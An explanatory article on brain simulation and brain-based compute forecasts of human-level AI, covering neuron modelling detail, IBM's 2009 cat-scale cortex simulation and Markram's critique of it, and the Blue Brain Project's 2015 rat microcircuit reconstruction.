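# Brain simulation claims and forecasts of human-level AI based on the brain's computing power

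## Neurons, levels of detail and forecasts from computing power

A brain simulation is a computer model of the activity of nerve cells. Over the past two decades, several teams have announced simulations at the scale of a cat, mouse, fly or human brain, and other scientists have disputed what those models show. Other researchers try to predict when AI will reach human level, roughly the point at which it can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Some of these forecasts start from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. Both subjects depend on how much of a neuron's biology a model must include to do what the neuron does, which neuroscientists have not settled.

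### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) explains that a typical neuron has a cell body, branches (dendrites) that receive signals from other neurons, and a long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms such as sodium and potassium different inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in and the voltage jumps. This brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions through which it affects other neurons.

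Most synapses are chemical. The arriving spike lets calcium into the tip of the axon, and the calcium can trigger the release of molecules that cross a thin gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron. The receptors open channels that push that neuron's voltage towards or away from its threshold. Modellers often summarise the expected size and direction of the push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the activity of the two neurons. Some changes last less than a second and others last for days, and neuroscientists think the lasting ones underlie learning and memory.

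Brains also signal in ways that this basic account leaves out. Some neurons release chemicals called neuromodulators, which spread to whole groups of cells. Some pairs of neurons pass current directly to each other through channels called gap junctions. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may take part in processing as well as maintenance. It is still unclear how much any of this matters to what a brain can do.

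The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. This figure comes from a 2009 study of four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample shows only that the average lies between about 73 and 99 billion. The only other study he found that used the same method examined the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15, or roughly 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron. The neuron count is therefore uncertain by less than a factor of two, and the synapse count by a factor of ten.

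A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers have had one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts, and the newer models that Zanichelli and colleagues review reproduce only specific behaviours. One reason is that most connectomes are made with electron microscopes, which show where the synapses are but reveal little about the molecules that set each synapse's strength and each neuron's excitability. Modellers have to measure those properties some other way or guess them.

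### Levels of detail

The coarsest brain models treat a whole population of neurons as one unit and track its average activity, such as its firing rate in spikes per second. They do not represent individual cells or the timing of individual spikes.

Point neurons bring the individual cell back, but as a single unit with no branches. The simplest common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and spikes at a threshold. One equation describes its voltage *u*:

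τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

Here *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the membrane's resistance, and τ is the time over which the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, u_rest. When *u* crosses the threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. The equation does not represent ion channels, and in its basic form it cannot produce bursts of spikes or a threshold that shifts with recent activity. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable and can reproduce bursting and many other firing patterns, but its variables do not correspond to particular channels. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, based on experiments on the squid's giant axon, represents the sodium and potassium channels. In its single-unit form it is also a point neuron, with no branches and every input arriving at the same place.

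A multicompartment model divides a neuron's branches into electrically separate compartments and lets current flow between neighbouring ones, so the location of an input matters. A stretch of dendrite can produce a local spike, or respond strongly only when several nearby inputs arrive together. Some models use thousands of compartments, although a handful, perhaps two to five, may be enough for many purposes. These models usually leave out chemistry, both the state of the proteins inside the cell and the slow spread of neuromodulators between cells.

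Models of molecules are more detailed still. Molecular dynamics follows individual atoms and can show how a single channel opens. It leaves out very little of the physics, but its runs cover a few microseconds at most, and many processes in channels take milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to supply numbers for coarser models, but don't expect anyone to simulate a brain with it.

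Modelers choose the level of detail for synapses separately from the neuron model. A synapse can be a fixed weight that produces an instantaneous jump in current. It can also produce a response that rises and fades, weaken when spikes arrive in quick succession, or change its weight according to a learning rule. A model may therefore have elaborate neurons and crude synapses, so a phrase like "biologically detailed" is not very informative unless the reader knows which parts are detailed.

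Added detail does not guarantee accuracy either. Each new channel or compartment brings parameters that researchers must measure or estimate, and quite different parameter values can produce the same spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which biological details are necessary central and unresolved, and say that only experiment can settle it. The answer matters for forecasts because the computing power a model needs rises steeply with each level of detail.

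### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took a distinction from computer science and applied it to brains. A simulation, in their sense, mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the internal causes that produce those results, at some chosen level of description. They also gave a formal version. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and produces outputs *O* through a function *g*:

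x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state, rule and output function simulates the brain if it starts from a closely matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if its internal rule is also the same as *f* once each model state is paired with a brain state. Real brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even a perfect copy would eventually drift from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

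Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. In May 2026, Max Schons, who led that project, told the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

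Teams that build large models of neural tissue generally use "simulation" more loosely, to mean any running model of neural activity, whether or not it behaves like the brain it is named after. This sense is more useful for judging announcements because it assumes nothing about a model's outputs or inner workings. An emulation is then a simulation shown to reproduce a particular brain's internal dynamics and behaviour at a stated level of detail.

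The level of detail a simulation needs depends on its purpose, so the level has to be stated. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of one computer emulating another. The emulator can skip many of the original machine's internal steps if it only has to reproduce the result of a calculation, but it may need a detailed model of the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect. Similarly, a neuron model that predicts average firing rates well enough may be useless for studying how a drug acts on an ion channel.

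### Size, activity and performance

A team that announces a brain-scale model may be claiming that the model matches the brain in size, internal activity or task performance. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The easiest claim to check is size, meaning that the model has about as many neurons or synapses as the animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the neurons. But a randomly wired network can have the same total as an accurately wired one. The total also doesn't show which parts of the brain the model includes. Of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, some 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up about a tenth of its volume, and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. A model could therefore reach four-fifths of the human count without any cortex.

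To support a claim about internal activity, researchers compare the model with recordings from living brains. One of the more advanced examples is ZAPBench, a test that uses recordings from zebrafish larvae. A model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity and has to predict the next 30. It is scored on its average error across more than 70,000 neurons. A model could score well and still have the wrong mechanism, because different parameters can produce the same activity. Better evidence comes from switching chosen neurons on or off in the animal, doing the same in the model, and comparing the results. Even comparing a model with recordings is hard for the human brain, because electrodes reach at most hundreds of cells at a time, and brain scanners measure neural activity only indirectly and at low resolution.

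Task performance concerns only inputs and outputs. One of Carlsmith's examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it. An AI system can perform such tasks without resembling a brain, and a model with 86 billion neurons and realistic average firing rates might fail all of them. Some neuroscientists have proposed a similar test for animals, the "embodied Turing test". A virtual beaver, for example, would pass if its dam-building were indistinguishable from a real beaver's, regardless of how the model worked internally.

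### From a brain estimate to a date

Forecasts of human-level AI are about task performance, and they usually measure computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. It is an incomplete measure of a computer's power because the computer also needs memory and fast connections between its parts, and these often limit brain models before arithmetic speed does.

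Running compute is the FLOP/s that a finished AI system needs to operate, and training compute is the total FLOP used to create it. During training, a program adjusts the system's internal numbers over a great many examples or attempts. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

The forecasting argument has three steps: estimate the brain's computing power, use that estimate to work out how much computing power human-level AI would need, and predict the year when that much will be available.

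Neural detail enters at the first step. The product of this step is a brain estimate, a figure in FLOP/s that is supposed to be enough to do what a human brain does. The most common method is a multiplication:

brain estimate ≈ number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten. Firing rates vary between brain regions and with what a person is doing, though recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes per second at rest. The number of operations needed each time a spike reaches a synapse depends on the level of detail. It is small if a synaptic weight captures everything important about the spike's arrival, and much larger if the local voltage in a branch of the neuron or the state of particular proteins also matters. A few estimates avoid this problem. The roboticist Hans Moravec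 estimated the computing needed to do what the retina does and scaled that up to the whole brain, which requires no view about neurons but assumes that the rest of the brain is like the retina.

Simulation announcements also bear on this first step. The amount of computing a team reports for its model is an estimate for the brain only if the model can do what the brain does. If it cannot, it may be missing details that would require more computing. Even a model that succeeded might include unnecessary details, and an AI system might do the same tasks with less computing by methods that no brain uses. So a sound brain estimate gives an amount that is enough, but the minimum could be lower.

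For the second step, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in effect used the brain estimate itself as the requirement, and looked for the date when computers would match the brain's running compute. The standard objection is that hardware is useless without the right software, which may be very hard to write. Both men recognised this and offered further arguments. Machine learning lets forecasters quantify part of the difficulty, because training turns compute and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. Training also involves running the system repeatedly (DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go against itself), so a system that needs more compute to run generally needs more to train. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Biological Anchors, uses this link to get from a brain estimate to a training requirement. In this literature, an anchor is a biological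 quantity used to estimate how much compute human-level AI needs.

The last step compares the requirement with a projection of available compute. The projection depends on the price of hardware, how much developers are willing to spend, and progress in algorithms, because a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, credits such models with using measurable quantities such as transistors and dollars, and with making forecasters state their assumptions. The point about measurability is fair for the projection, but much less so for the estimate of the brain's computing power, which nobody can measure directly. The review names Cotra's model as the most influential of this kind, and reports that AI has since progressed faster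 than the model assumed when it gave its original median of about 2050.

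## IBM's cat-scale cortex simulation of 2009

In November 2009, researchers from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced a simulation with about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than they estimated a cat's cerebral cortex contains. *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, a paper by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan, Steven Esser, Horst Simon and Dharmendra Modha, described the simulation and won that year's Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing. Five days after the announcement, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led a competing project, wrote to IBM calling the work a hoax. More important for forecasting, the team estimated that simulating a human cortex in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s.

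### From mouse scale to cat scale

Modha's group at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California began with models of rodent brains. Modha (2007) described a model with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses per neuron, wired in a synthetic pattern. Simulating one second of activity took 10 seconds. Later that year the group presented a "rat-scale" model with 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses, run on a computer with eight times as many processors.

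Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, explained how the group's simulator, C2, saves work. C2 updates every neuron at each time step, which is one millisecond in the rat-scale model, but it updates a synapse only when one of the neurons it connects spikes. Synapses still account for most of the work because there are so many of them. If each neuron in the rat-scale model spikes once a second, C2 makes 55 billion neuron updates and nearly 900 billion synapse updates for each second of simulated activity.

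Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, listed the group's main runs in round numbers. The table adds the memory available per synapse (the computer's total memory divided by the number of synapses).

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Memory | Memory per synapse | Time step | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of mouse scale, December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 | 1 TB | 20 bytes | 1 ms | 10 |
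| Rat scale, April 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 32,768 | 8 TB | 18 bytes | 1 ms | 10 |
| 1% of human scale, March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32,768 | 32 TB | 16 bytes | 0.1 ms | 100–1,000 |
| Cat scale, announced November 2009 | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 147,456 | 144 TB | 14 bytes | 0.1 ms | 100–1,000 |

The cat-scale simulation ran on Dawn, an IBM Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Modha gave its real-time factor (the number of seconds needed to simulate one second of brain activity) as 100 to 1,000 in one place and 83 in another. The factor depends on how active the network is, because each spike triggers work at thousands of synapses, and this may explain the difference.

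C2's neurons were point neurons without ion channels, though they fired more slowly under sustained input. The synapses were more elaborate, reproducing how four major types of synaptic channel respond to time and voltage. Their strengths changed through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a learning rule that strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron tends to spike just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed.

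No connectome of a cat's cortex existed, so the team based much of the wiring on statistics from a detailed study of the cat's cortical circuits. The model therefore had roughly the right proportions of connections, but not the connections of any actual cat. It also included the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. The simulated cortex did not yet have separate visual or motor areas, or long-range connections between such areas. Modha said the team was working on both.

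### What fits in 14 bytes

Memory limited the size of the model, because C2 had to keep the state of every synapse in the computer's main memory to run at a reasonable speed. The largest model had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, so the computer's 144 terabytes allowed nearly 17 bytes per synapse. At 100 bytes each, the neurons would need only about 0.16 terabytes.

A computer usually stores a number in four bytes, so 14 bytes can hold three numbers with two bytes left over. A programmer could, for example, use four bytes to identify the receiving neuron, four for the synapse's weight, four for the time of its last spike and two for the delay before a spike arrives. That is enough for a synapse that learns, but it leaves no room for the state of the proteins at that synapse, or for the local voltage and calcium level in the branch where it sits.

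Point neurons make this saving possible because the program can keep one running total per neuron for each type of channel, instead of a separate record for every synapse. If the team had given its neurons branches, the program would have had to store each synapse's position on them and keep separate totals for each section of branch.

### The paper, the press release and the headlines

The paper's main result concerned size and computing, as its subtitle, *Cortical Simulations with 10^9 Neurons, 10^13 Synapses*, suggests. The team also gave the model a stimulus and watched a wave of activity spread through its layers, in a pattern that Modha called "remarkably similar" to experiments with real brains. The network alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep. This is modest evidence, because the team compared general patterns of activity and didn't test whether the model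 could predict recordings from a particular animal. In one demonstration the stimulus was IBM's logo, and Modha warned viewers that the model was not learning the logo.

He also wrote that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese" and the cat-scale one "does not chase the rat". In 2007 he had answered the question "Is it a Rat Brain?" with "No" and added that biophysical realism was not the aim. But the paper's abstract, as quoted in CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain*, said that real-time simulations at human scale were "not only within reach, but indeed appear inevitable".

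IBM's press release described the run as the first "near real-time" cortical simulation to exceed the scale of a cat's cortex. That description is hard to defend, because the run was 83 to 1,000 times slower than real time. It might have suited the rat-scale model of 2007, which was about 10 times slower. The release also presented the simulation as a step towards a "cognitive computing chip", which was its main purpose. SyNAPSE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA to develop electronics inspired by the brain, funded the work. Modha described the simulation as equivalent to 1,000 future chips with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses each. Simple neurons make sense for that purpose, since engineers would have to build every extra detail into the hardware.

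Many headline writers dropped the word "scale". The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009) included Modha's warning that the system would not behave like a cat, but only in the body text. CRN also said further down in its article that the simulation could not replicate an animal's behaviour. Discover magazine reported a simulation that "packs more brainpower than a cat" and credited it to BlueMatter, a separate IBM algorithm for mapping the human brain's long-range fibres from scans. The title of Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) also claimed "all of the cat brain".

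According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Modha corrected every journalist who interviewed him: "No, no, it's not a cat brain. A cat-SCALE simulation." He deserves credit for that, but the misunderstanding was easy to foresee, because his team had chosen to compare the model's size to a cat's cortex and to put the word "cat" in the paper's title.

### Markram's letter

Markram addressed his letter of 23 November to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, and sent copies to many reporters. He had the expertise to judge the work because he had done pioneering experiments on the learning rule that C2 used. He also had an interest in the outcome because he led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was building much more detailed models of rat cortex on another IBM Blue Gene. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) presented him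 as a competitor in both its headline and its text.

In the first of the letter's six numbered points, which concerns biology, Markram objected that C2's neurons were points with no branches and no detailed ion channels, and so left out 99.999 percent of the brain. His description of the neurons is accurate, and Modha had published a similar one. The percentage is rhetoric, because the letter contains no calculation to support it. Markram also exaggerated when he called the neuron equation the simplest imaginable and the synapses "totally trivial". C2's neurons slowed their firing under sustained input, which a basic leaky integrate-and-fire neuron does not do, and the synapses had four types of channel and a learning rule. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung ranked C2's neurons as less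 realistic than Blue Brain's but more realistic than units that only add up weighted inputs. By that ranking, Markram was also wrong to call the model an ordinary artificial neural network.

He also wrote that the simulation was "light years away from a cat brain" and not close even to an ant's brain in complexity. C2 simulated far more neurons than an ant has, so he cannot have meant size. If he meant what the system could do, he was right. An ant finds food and its way home, while the model had no senses, no body and no task. Every other large simulation at the time, including his own, lacked them too. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that as far as he knew nobody had yet built a synthetic nematode, let alone a fruit fly that could react to a drink of sugar water.

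The letter also objected to wording. Markram considered it unethical to call the model a cat simulation, dismissed the succession of mouse, rat and cat as a publicity stunt, and was angry that Modha spoke of "reverse engineering" the brain. Some of this criticism is misplaced, because Modha had denied that the model was a cat's brain, and Markram's remark that no qualified neuroscientist would think it close to one contradicts nothing in the paper. The complaint about reverse engineering is fairer, because Modha had written that his field "seeks to engineer the mind by reverse engineering the brain", and connecting simple neurons according to average statistics is at best a small part of that.

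Markram's weakest points concern computing. He claimed that several existing simulators could do the same thing, and that his own group could do it "immediately" on such a machine. Chandler doubted that other neural simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory, and was impressed that C2 had spread the work across processors with a deviation of only 0.3 percent. He had no obvious reason to flatter IBM, since Boston University was working for two of its competitors in the DARPA programme. Markram had a stronger case that size alone was not new. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model that bears his name, had earlier run a model with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, according to a copy of his description on acamedia.info. It had no learning, so the program did not have to store a changing strength for each synapse. One second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors,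 more than 4 million times slower than real time. IBM's achievement was to run a very large model, with synapses that learn, thousands of times faster than that.

### What branches would have cost

The letter doesn't discuss how much computation the missing biology would require, but its first point greatly affects that amount. In a rough calculation with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, a billion point neurons need 10^13 updates per simulated second. If each neuron spikes once a second, the 10 trillion synapses need another 2 × 10^13, for a total of 3 × 10^13.

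Seung reported that Markram's group divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments. With 300 compartments per neuron, the number of neuron updates alone would rise to 3 × 10^15. The simulation would then need about 100 times as much computation, if updating a compartment takes as much work as updating a point neuron or a synapse. On the same computer, one second of activity would have taken between two hours and a little over a day to simulate. Including ion channels in every compartment would increase that time.

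If the brain's abilities depend on those branches, an estimate of the required computing power based on C2 is too low by a factor of 100 or more. Otherwise, Markram's objection doesn't affect estimates of the computing power needed to match what a brain does, however important the branches are for understanding how one works. The letter lists what the model left out but gives no evidence about which omissions matter.

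### The replies

IBM seems to have said little in public. A blog post from December 2009, *MITS RENEWED FOCUS ON A.I., AND IBMS KITTY BRAINS*, reports that the company stood by its announcement, but it also mistakes Markram for an IBM project director, so it is weak evidence. Modha's position did not change much. In a later article about the brain-inspired chip that came out of the programme, he wrote that his team had not built a brain of any kind.

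Outside opinion was divided, and not only along the lines of the two camps. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* conceded that Markram "has a point", but mainly because nobody should expect a sudden breakthrough in artificial intelligence. IEEE Spectrum defended the prize, noting that the Gordon Bell award is for advances in high-performance computing, which the team had shown. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* includes a similar comment from Michel McCoy, who directed Livermore's computing programme. He was pleased with the runs partly because they used every node and all the memory of a new machine, which helped the laboratory find faults in it.

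Several neuroscientists criticised both projects. Seung argued that Markram had cast doubt on his own work as well, since anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that they resemble a brain. He thought neither side had a well-defined test of whether it was making progress. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* similarly concluded that both simulations resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy far more than the behaviour of a cat. Both lacked sensory inputs, motor outputs, a cerebellum, an amygdala and a spinal cord. The article suggested that Modha and Markram compare their models directly to find out how much function a model loses by using simple neurons. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that the dispute was hard to settle because, without a basic theory of cognition, nobody knows which part of the brain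 a model has to get right.

### The extrapolation to 10^18 FLOP/s

The team's estimate for a human-scale run follows from three numbers. Dawn could perform 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The model was about 4.5 percent of the size of the human cortex, and it ran at 1/83 of real time. To get a full-size model one divides by 0.045, and to reach real time one multiplies by 83:

0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 0.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

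This is close to the figure that Modha published, "over 1 EFLop/s", or 10^18 FLOP/s. The same scaling turns 144 terabytes of memory into 3.2 petabytes, while Modha's estimate was 4 petabytes. He then extended the trend in supercomputer speeds since the early 1990s by ten years, and concluded that a human-scale simulation in near real time might become possible in 2019. Markram had promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years. It is odd that they agreed on the date, because Markram's kind of neuron requires much more computing.

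The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. Modha's other real-time factors, 100 and 1,000, give 1.1 × 10^18 and 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the result can change by an order of magnitude depending on which of his published factors is used. The 4.5 percent figure is consistent with a model of one billion neurons and the 22 billion cortical neurons that he assumed in 2007. With the count of 16 billion given earlier, the model would be about 6 percent of a human cortex, and the requirement would be roughly a quarter lower. The estimate also covers only the cortex and thalamus, so it leaves out the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons.

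The figure of 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s is Dawn's peak speed, not the amount of arithmetic the model needed. The simulation ran 83 times slower than real time, so Dawn could have done about 4 × 10^16 operations per simulated second. That is more than 1,000 operations for each of the 3 × 10^13 updates worked out above, while a simple neuron or synapse should need a few dozen at most. Unless the neurons were spiking far more than once a second, the processors probably spent most of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A computer with better connections could have run the same model with far fewer FLOP/s.

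Modha's earlier estimate shows how much the result depends on the model. In 2007 he scaled up the rat-scale run by a factor of 400 and got 36.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a human cortex, about 27 times less than in 2009. The 2007 figure was for a simulation running about nine times slower than real time, and correcting for that leaves a threefold difference. The 2009 model had a time step ten times shorter, which could account for the rest. Modha said in 2007 that before asking what a human-scale simulation would take, "we must agree upon the complexity of neurons and synapses to be simulated".

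Simulating more synapses proved easier than reaching real-time speed. In 2012, Wong, Preissl and colleagues reported in *10^14* a simulation with 1.37 × 10^14 synapses that ran 1,542 times slower than real time on a newer Livermore supercomputer. They used a different simulator, Compass, which Modha (2012) introduced as a tool for designing the team's chip, so the model and the amount of computation it required were also different.

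The 10^18 FLOP/s figure is therefore the computing power needed to run one chosen model on one type of computer. The brain may need far more, because the model did nothing that a cat's cortex does. It may also need far less, because nobody showed that the brain's work requires updating every neuron 10,000 times a second. Researchers who use the computing requirements of simulations to estimate the brain's computing power still have to argue that a model with this much detail would work if someone wired and trained it correctly.

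## The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

Unlike IBM, Markram assumed that a useful brain model needs neurons with realistic branches, ion channels and synapses. He started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university. The Human Brain Project, a European research programme that cost about €1 billion, later took on some of its aims. Neither project simulated a human brain, but Blue Brain built very detailed models of rat cortex, which show how much a team has to infer when it works at that level of detail.

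### A human brain within ten years

Markram (2009), in *A brain in a supercomputer*, a talk at the TEDGlobal conference, said that his mission was to build "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He wanted to use it for research on mental disorders and to partly replace animal experiments. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and he promised that if the project succeeded, his team would send a hologram to address the conference.

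At that point Blue Brain had a model of one column of rodent cortex, with roughly 10,000 neurons and 10 million synapses. Markram said that each neuron needed about as much computing as a laptop provides, and that the human cortex has about a million columns. Simulating all of them in real time would therefore have needed a million times as much computing as simulating one. Reaching that level in ten years would have required computing power to double every six months, about twice as fast as the leading supercomputers were improving.

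Markram also told the audience that only "a handful of equations" were needed to simulate the cortex's activity. That is roughly true, but the equations contain constants that differ between types of neuron and between parts of the same neuron, and finding those constants turned out to be most of the work. When the team stimulated the column, patterns of electrical activity appeared, and he said these held all the information about the stimulus. He described no test of this claim and acknowledged that nobody had trained the column to perceive anything.

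The Human Brain Project began in 2013. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) puts its budget at roughly €1 billion over a decade, while *Brainstorm* (Science|Business, 2014) gives €1.2 billion. Blue Brain continued alongside it in Lausanne and published its best-known result in 2015.

### Building a piece of cortex from sparse data

Nobody could measure every neuron and synapse in even a small block of cortex, so Blue Brain measured samples, looked for rules, and had a program fill in the rest. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from two-week-old rats, in the area that processes touch on the hind limb. The model had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

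The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain and stained them. Only 2,052 of the stains were clear enough for experts to classify the cells, and the team traced 1,009 of those cells in three dimensions. The team sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape and position. Slicing had cut off some of the branches, so the team used a program to repair them, then make extra copies of each neuron with slightly different branch angles and lengths.

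Each model neuron had multiple compartments and up to 13 kinds of ion channel. The team had no measurements of how many channels of each kind were in each stretch of branch, so it used a program to adjust the numbers until the model's spikes matched recordings in height, width and frequency. It then tested the models on stimuli not used in the fitting and kept the roughly 40 percent that responded realistically. This is a good test of a neuron's behaviour, but a model with the wrong mix of channels can still pass it.

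The wiring required much bolder inference. The team had no connectome of this tissue, so it packed the model neurons into the block and had a program find every place where one neuron's axon came close enough to another's dendrite to form a synapse. There were about 638 million such places, far more than the number of synapses that real axons form. The program removed the excess in several steps:

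1. It deleted some of the contacts at random.
2. It deleted all the contacts between two neurons if they had too few, because connected neurons in real cortex usually share several synapses.
3. It deleted more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements.

About one contact in 17 survived. As in IBM's model, the wiring is statistically plausible but does not belong to any particular animal.

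The team also had to set the strengths of the synapses. The model had 1,941 kinds of connection between its types of neuron, and nobody had measured the synaptic strength for the vast majority of them. The team sorted the known values into broad classes, such as excitatory neurons connecting to other excitatory neurons, and gave each unmeasured connection the average for its class. It checked the result against ten kinds of connection that it had not used to set the strengths. The correlation between simulated and measured responses was 0.6, which is respectable but leaves a lot of error in individual connections. The published strengths had produced responses that were too weak, so the team had tripled them for excitatory synapses and doubled them for inhibitory ones. It attributed the discrepancy to a known fault in the measuring technique, and other studies had found errors of similar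 size.

The simulation left out most of the tissue's input. The team estimated that only 20 percent of the synapses in the block came from neurons inside it, and that the other 147 million or so came from fibres originating elsewhere. In most runs the team compensated for the missing input by injecting a steady current into every neuron. In some it added fibres from the thalamus, which account for about 1 percent of the synapses.

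### What the model reproduced

At the calcium level normally used in experiments on brain slices, the simulated tissue produced bursts of activity about once a second, as real slices do. When the team lowered the calcium to the level found in a living brain, the activity became irregular. The team then lowered the calcium in real slices and saw the same change. This is the paper's most convincing result because the team ran the simulation before the experiment.

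Markram and colleagues also compared the model with published experiments on living animals, without adjusting its parameters to fit them. To reproduce an experiment that recorded how neurons respond when a single whisker moves, they simulated a pulse in 60 thalamic fibres. As in the animals, inhibitory neurons tended to respond first and most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, but fewer neurons reduced their firing than in the animals. The model also reproduced precisely timed sequences of spikes in groups of three neurons. Some of its neurons fired in step with the rest of the population and others fired independently, as in recordings, but the proportion that fired in step was somewhat too high.

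The paper's summary says that the simulations matched experiments "without parameter tuning", which is a little generous. The team did not choose new settings for each experiment, but it did choose an important one, the calcium level. It ran all the comparisons with living animals close to the level at which the network switches between synchronised and irregular activity, and reported that the effects appeared only there. The evidence is still much stronger than IBM's for its cat-scale model, because it includes several specific comparisons and a successful prediction.

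None of the tests required the model to do anything an animal does. The closest was an experiment on whether single neurons responded differently to stimuli at two different places. Many neurons responded at measurably different times if the places were 150 micrometres apart, and a few did so at 50. Their spikes therefore carried information about the stimulus's location, but no other part of the model used it to make a decision or control a movement.

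The model could not have learned a task either, because its synapses had no lasting plasticity. They weakened or strengthened briefly when spikes came in quick succession, and then recovered. IBM's much simpler model did have a learning rule. Blue Brain's model represented the shapes and electrical properties of its neurons in extreme detail, but it left out gap junctions, glia and neuromodulators, as the paper acknowledges.

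### Was there enough data, and which details matter?

In the excerpt in Scientific American, Seung objected that Blue Brain's researchers did not know how to connect their simulated neurons. They relied on Peters' rule, the assumption that synapses form with some probability wherever axons and dendrites meet. Exceptions had already been found, and Seung suspected that the rule had survived only because nobody had a connectome to test it against. If the wiring was wrong, the simulation would be wrong too. He added that a simulation would also need good models of the neurons, which researchers lacked for the worm C. elegans.

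The 2015 model partly addressed Seung's criticism. Its program favored pairs of neurons with several contacts rather than simply accepting chance contacts. This produced a pattern that an independent electron-microscope study had found and that the plain rule does not predict. But the project's later work also supports Seung. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* reports that the shape and position of neurons are enough to explain which cells one major class of inhibitory neuron connects to, but that the model needs extra rules for two other classes.

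Other critics thought the effort had come too early. According to Science|Business, they believed more basic research was needed before anyone could usefully model the brain on a computer. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, told the Guardian that building a larger simulation of the human brain was "radically premature".

The 2015 paper argues that measurements constrain one another, so a team doesn't need to measure everything. In its example, published counts of neurons in rat cortex ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. The team did its own count and found about 109,000, so the attempt to build the model had exposed an error in the data. But this works only when there are two independent measurements to compare, and most of the synaptic strengths had never been measured.

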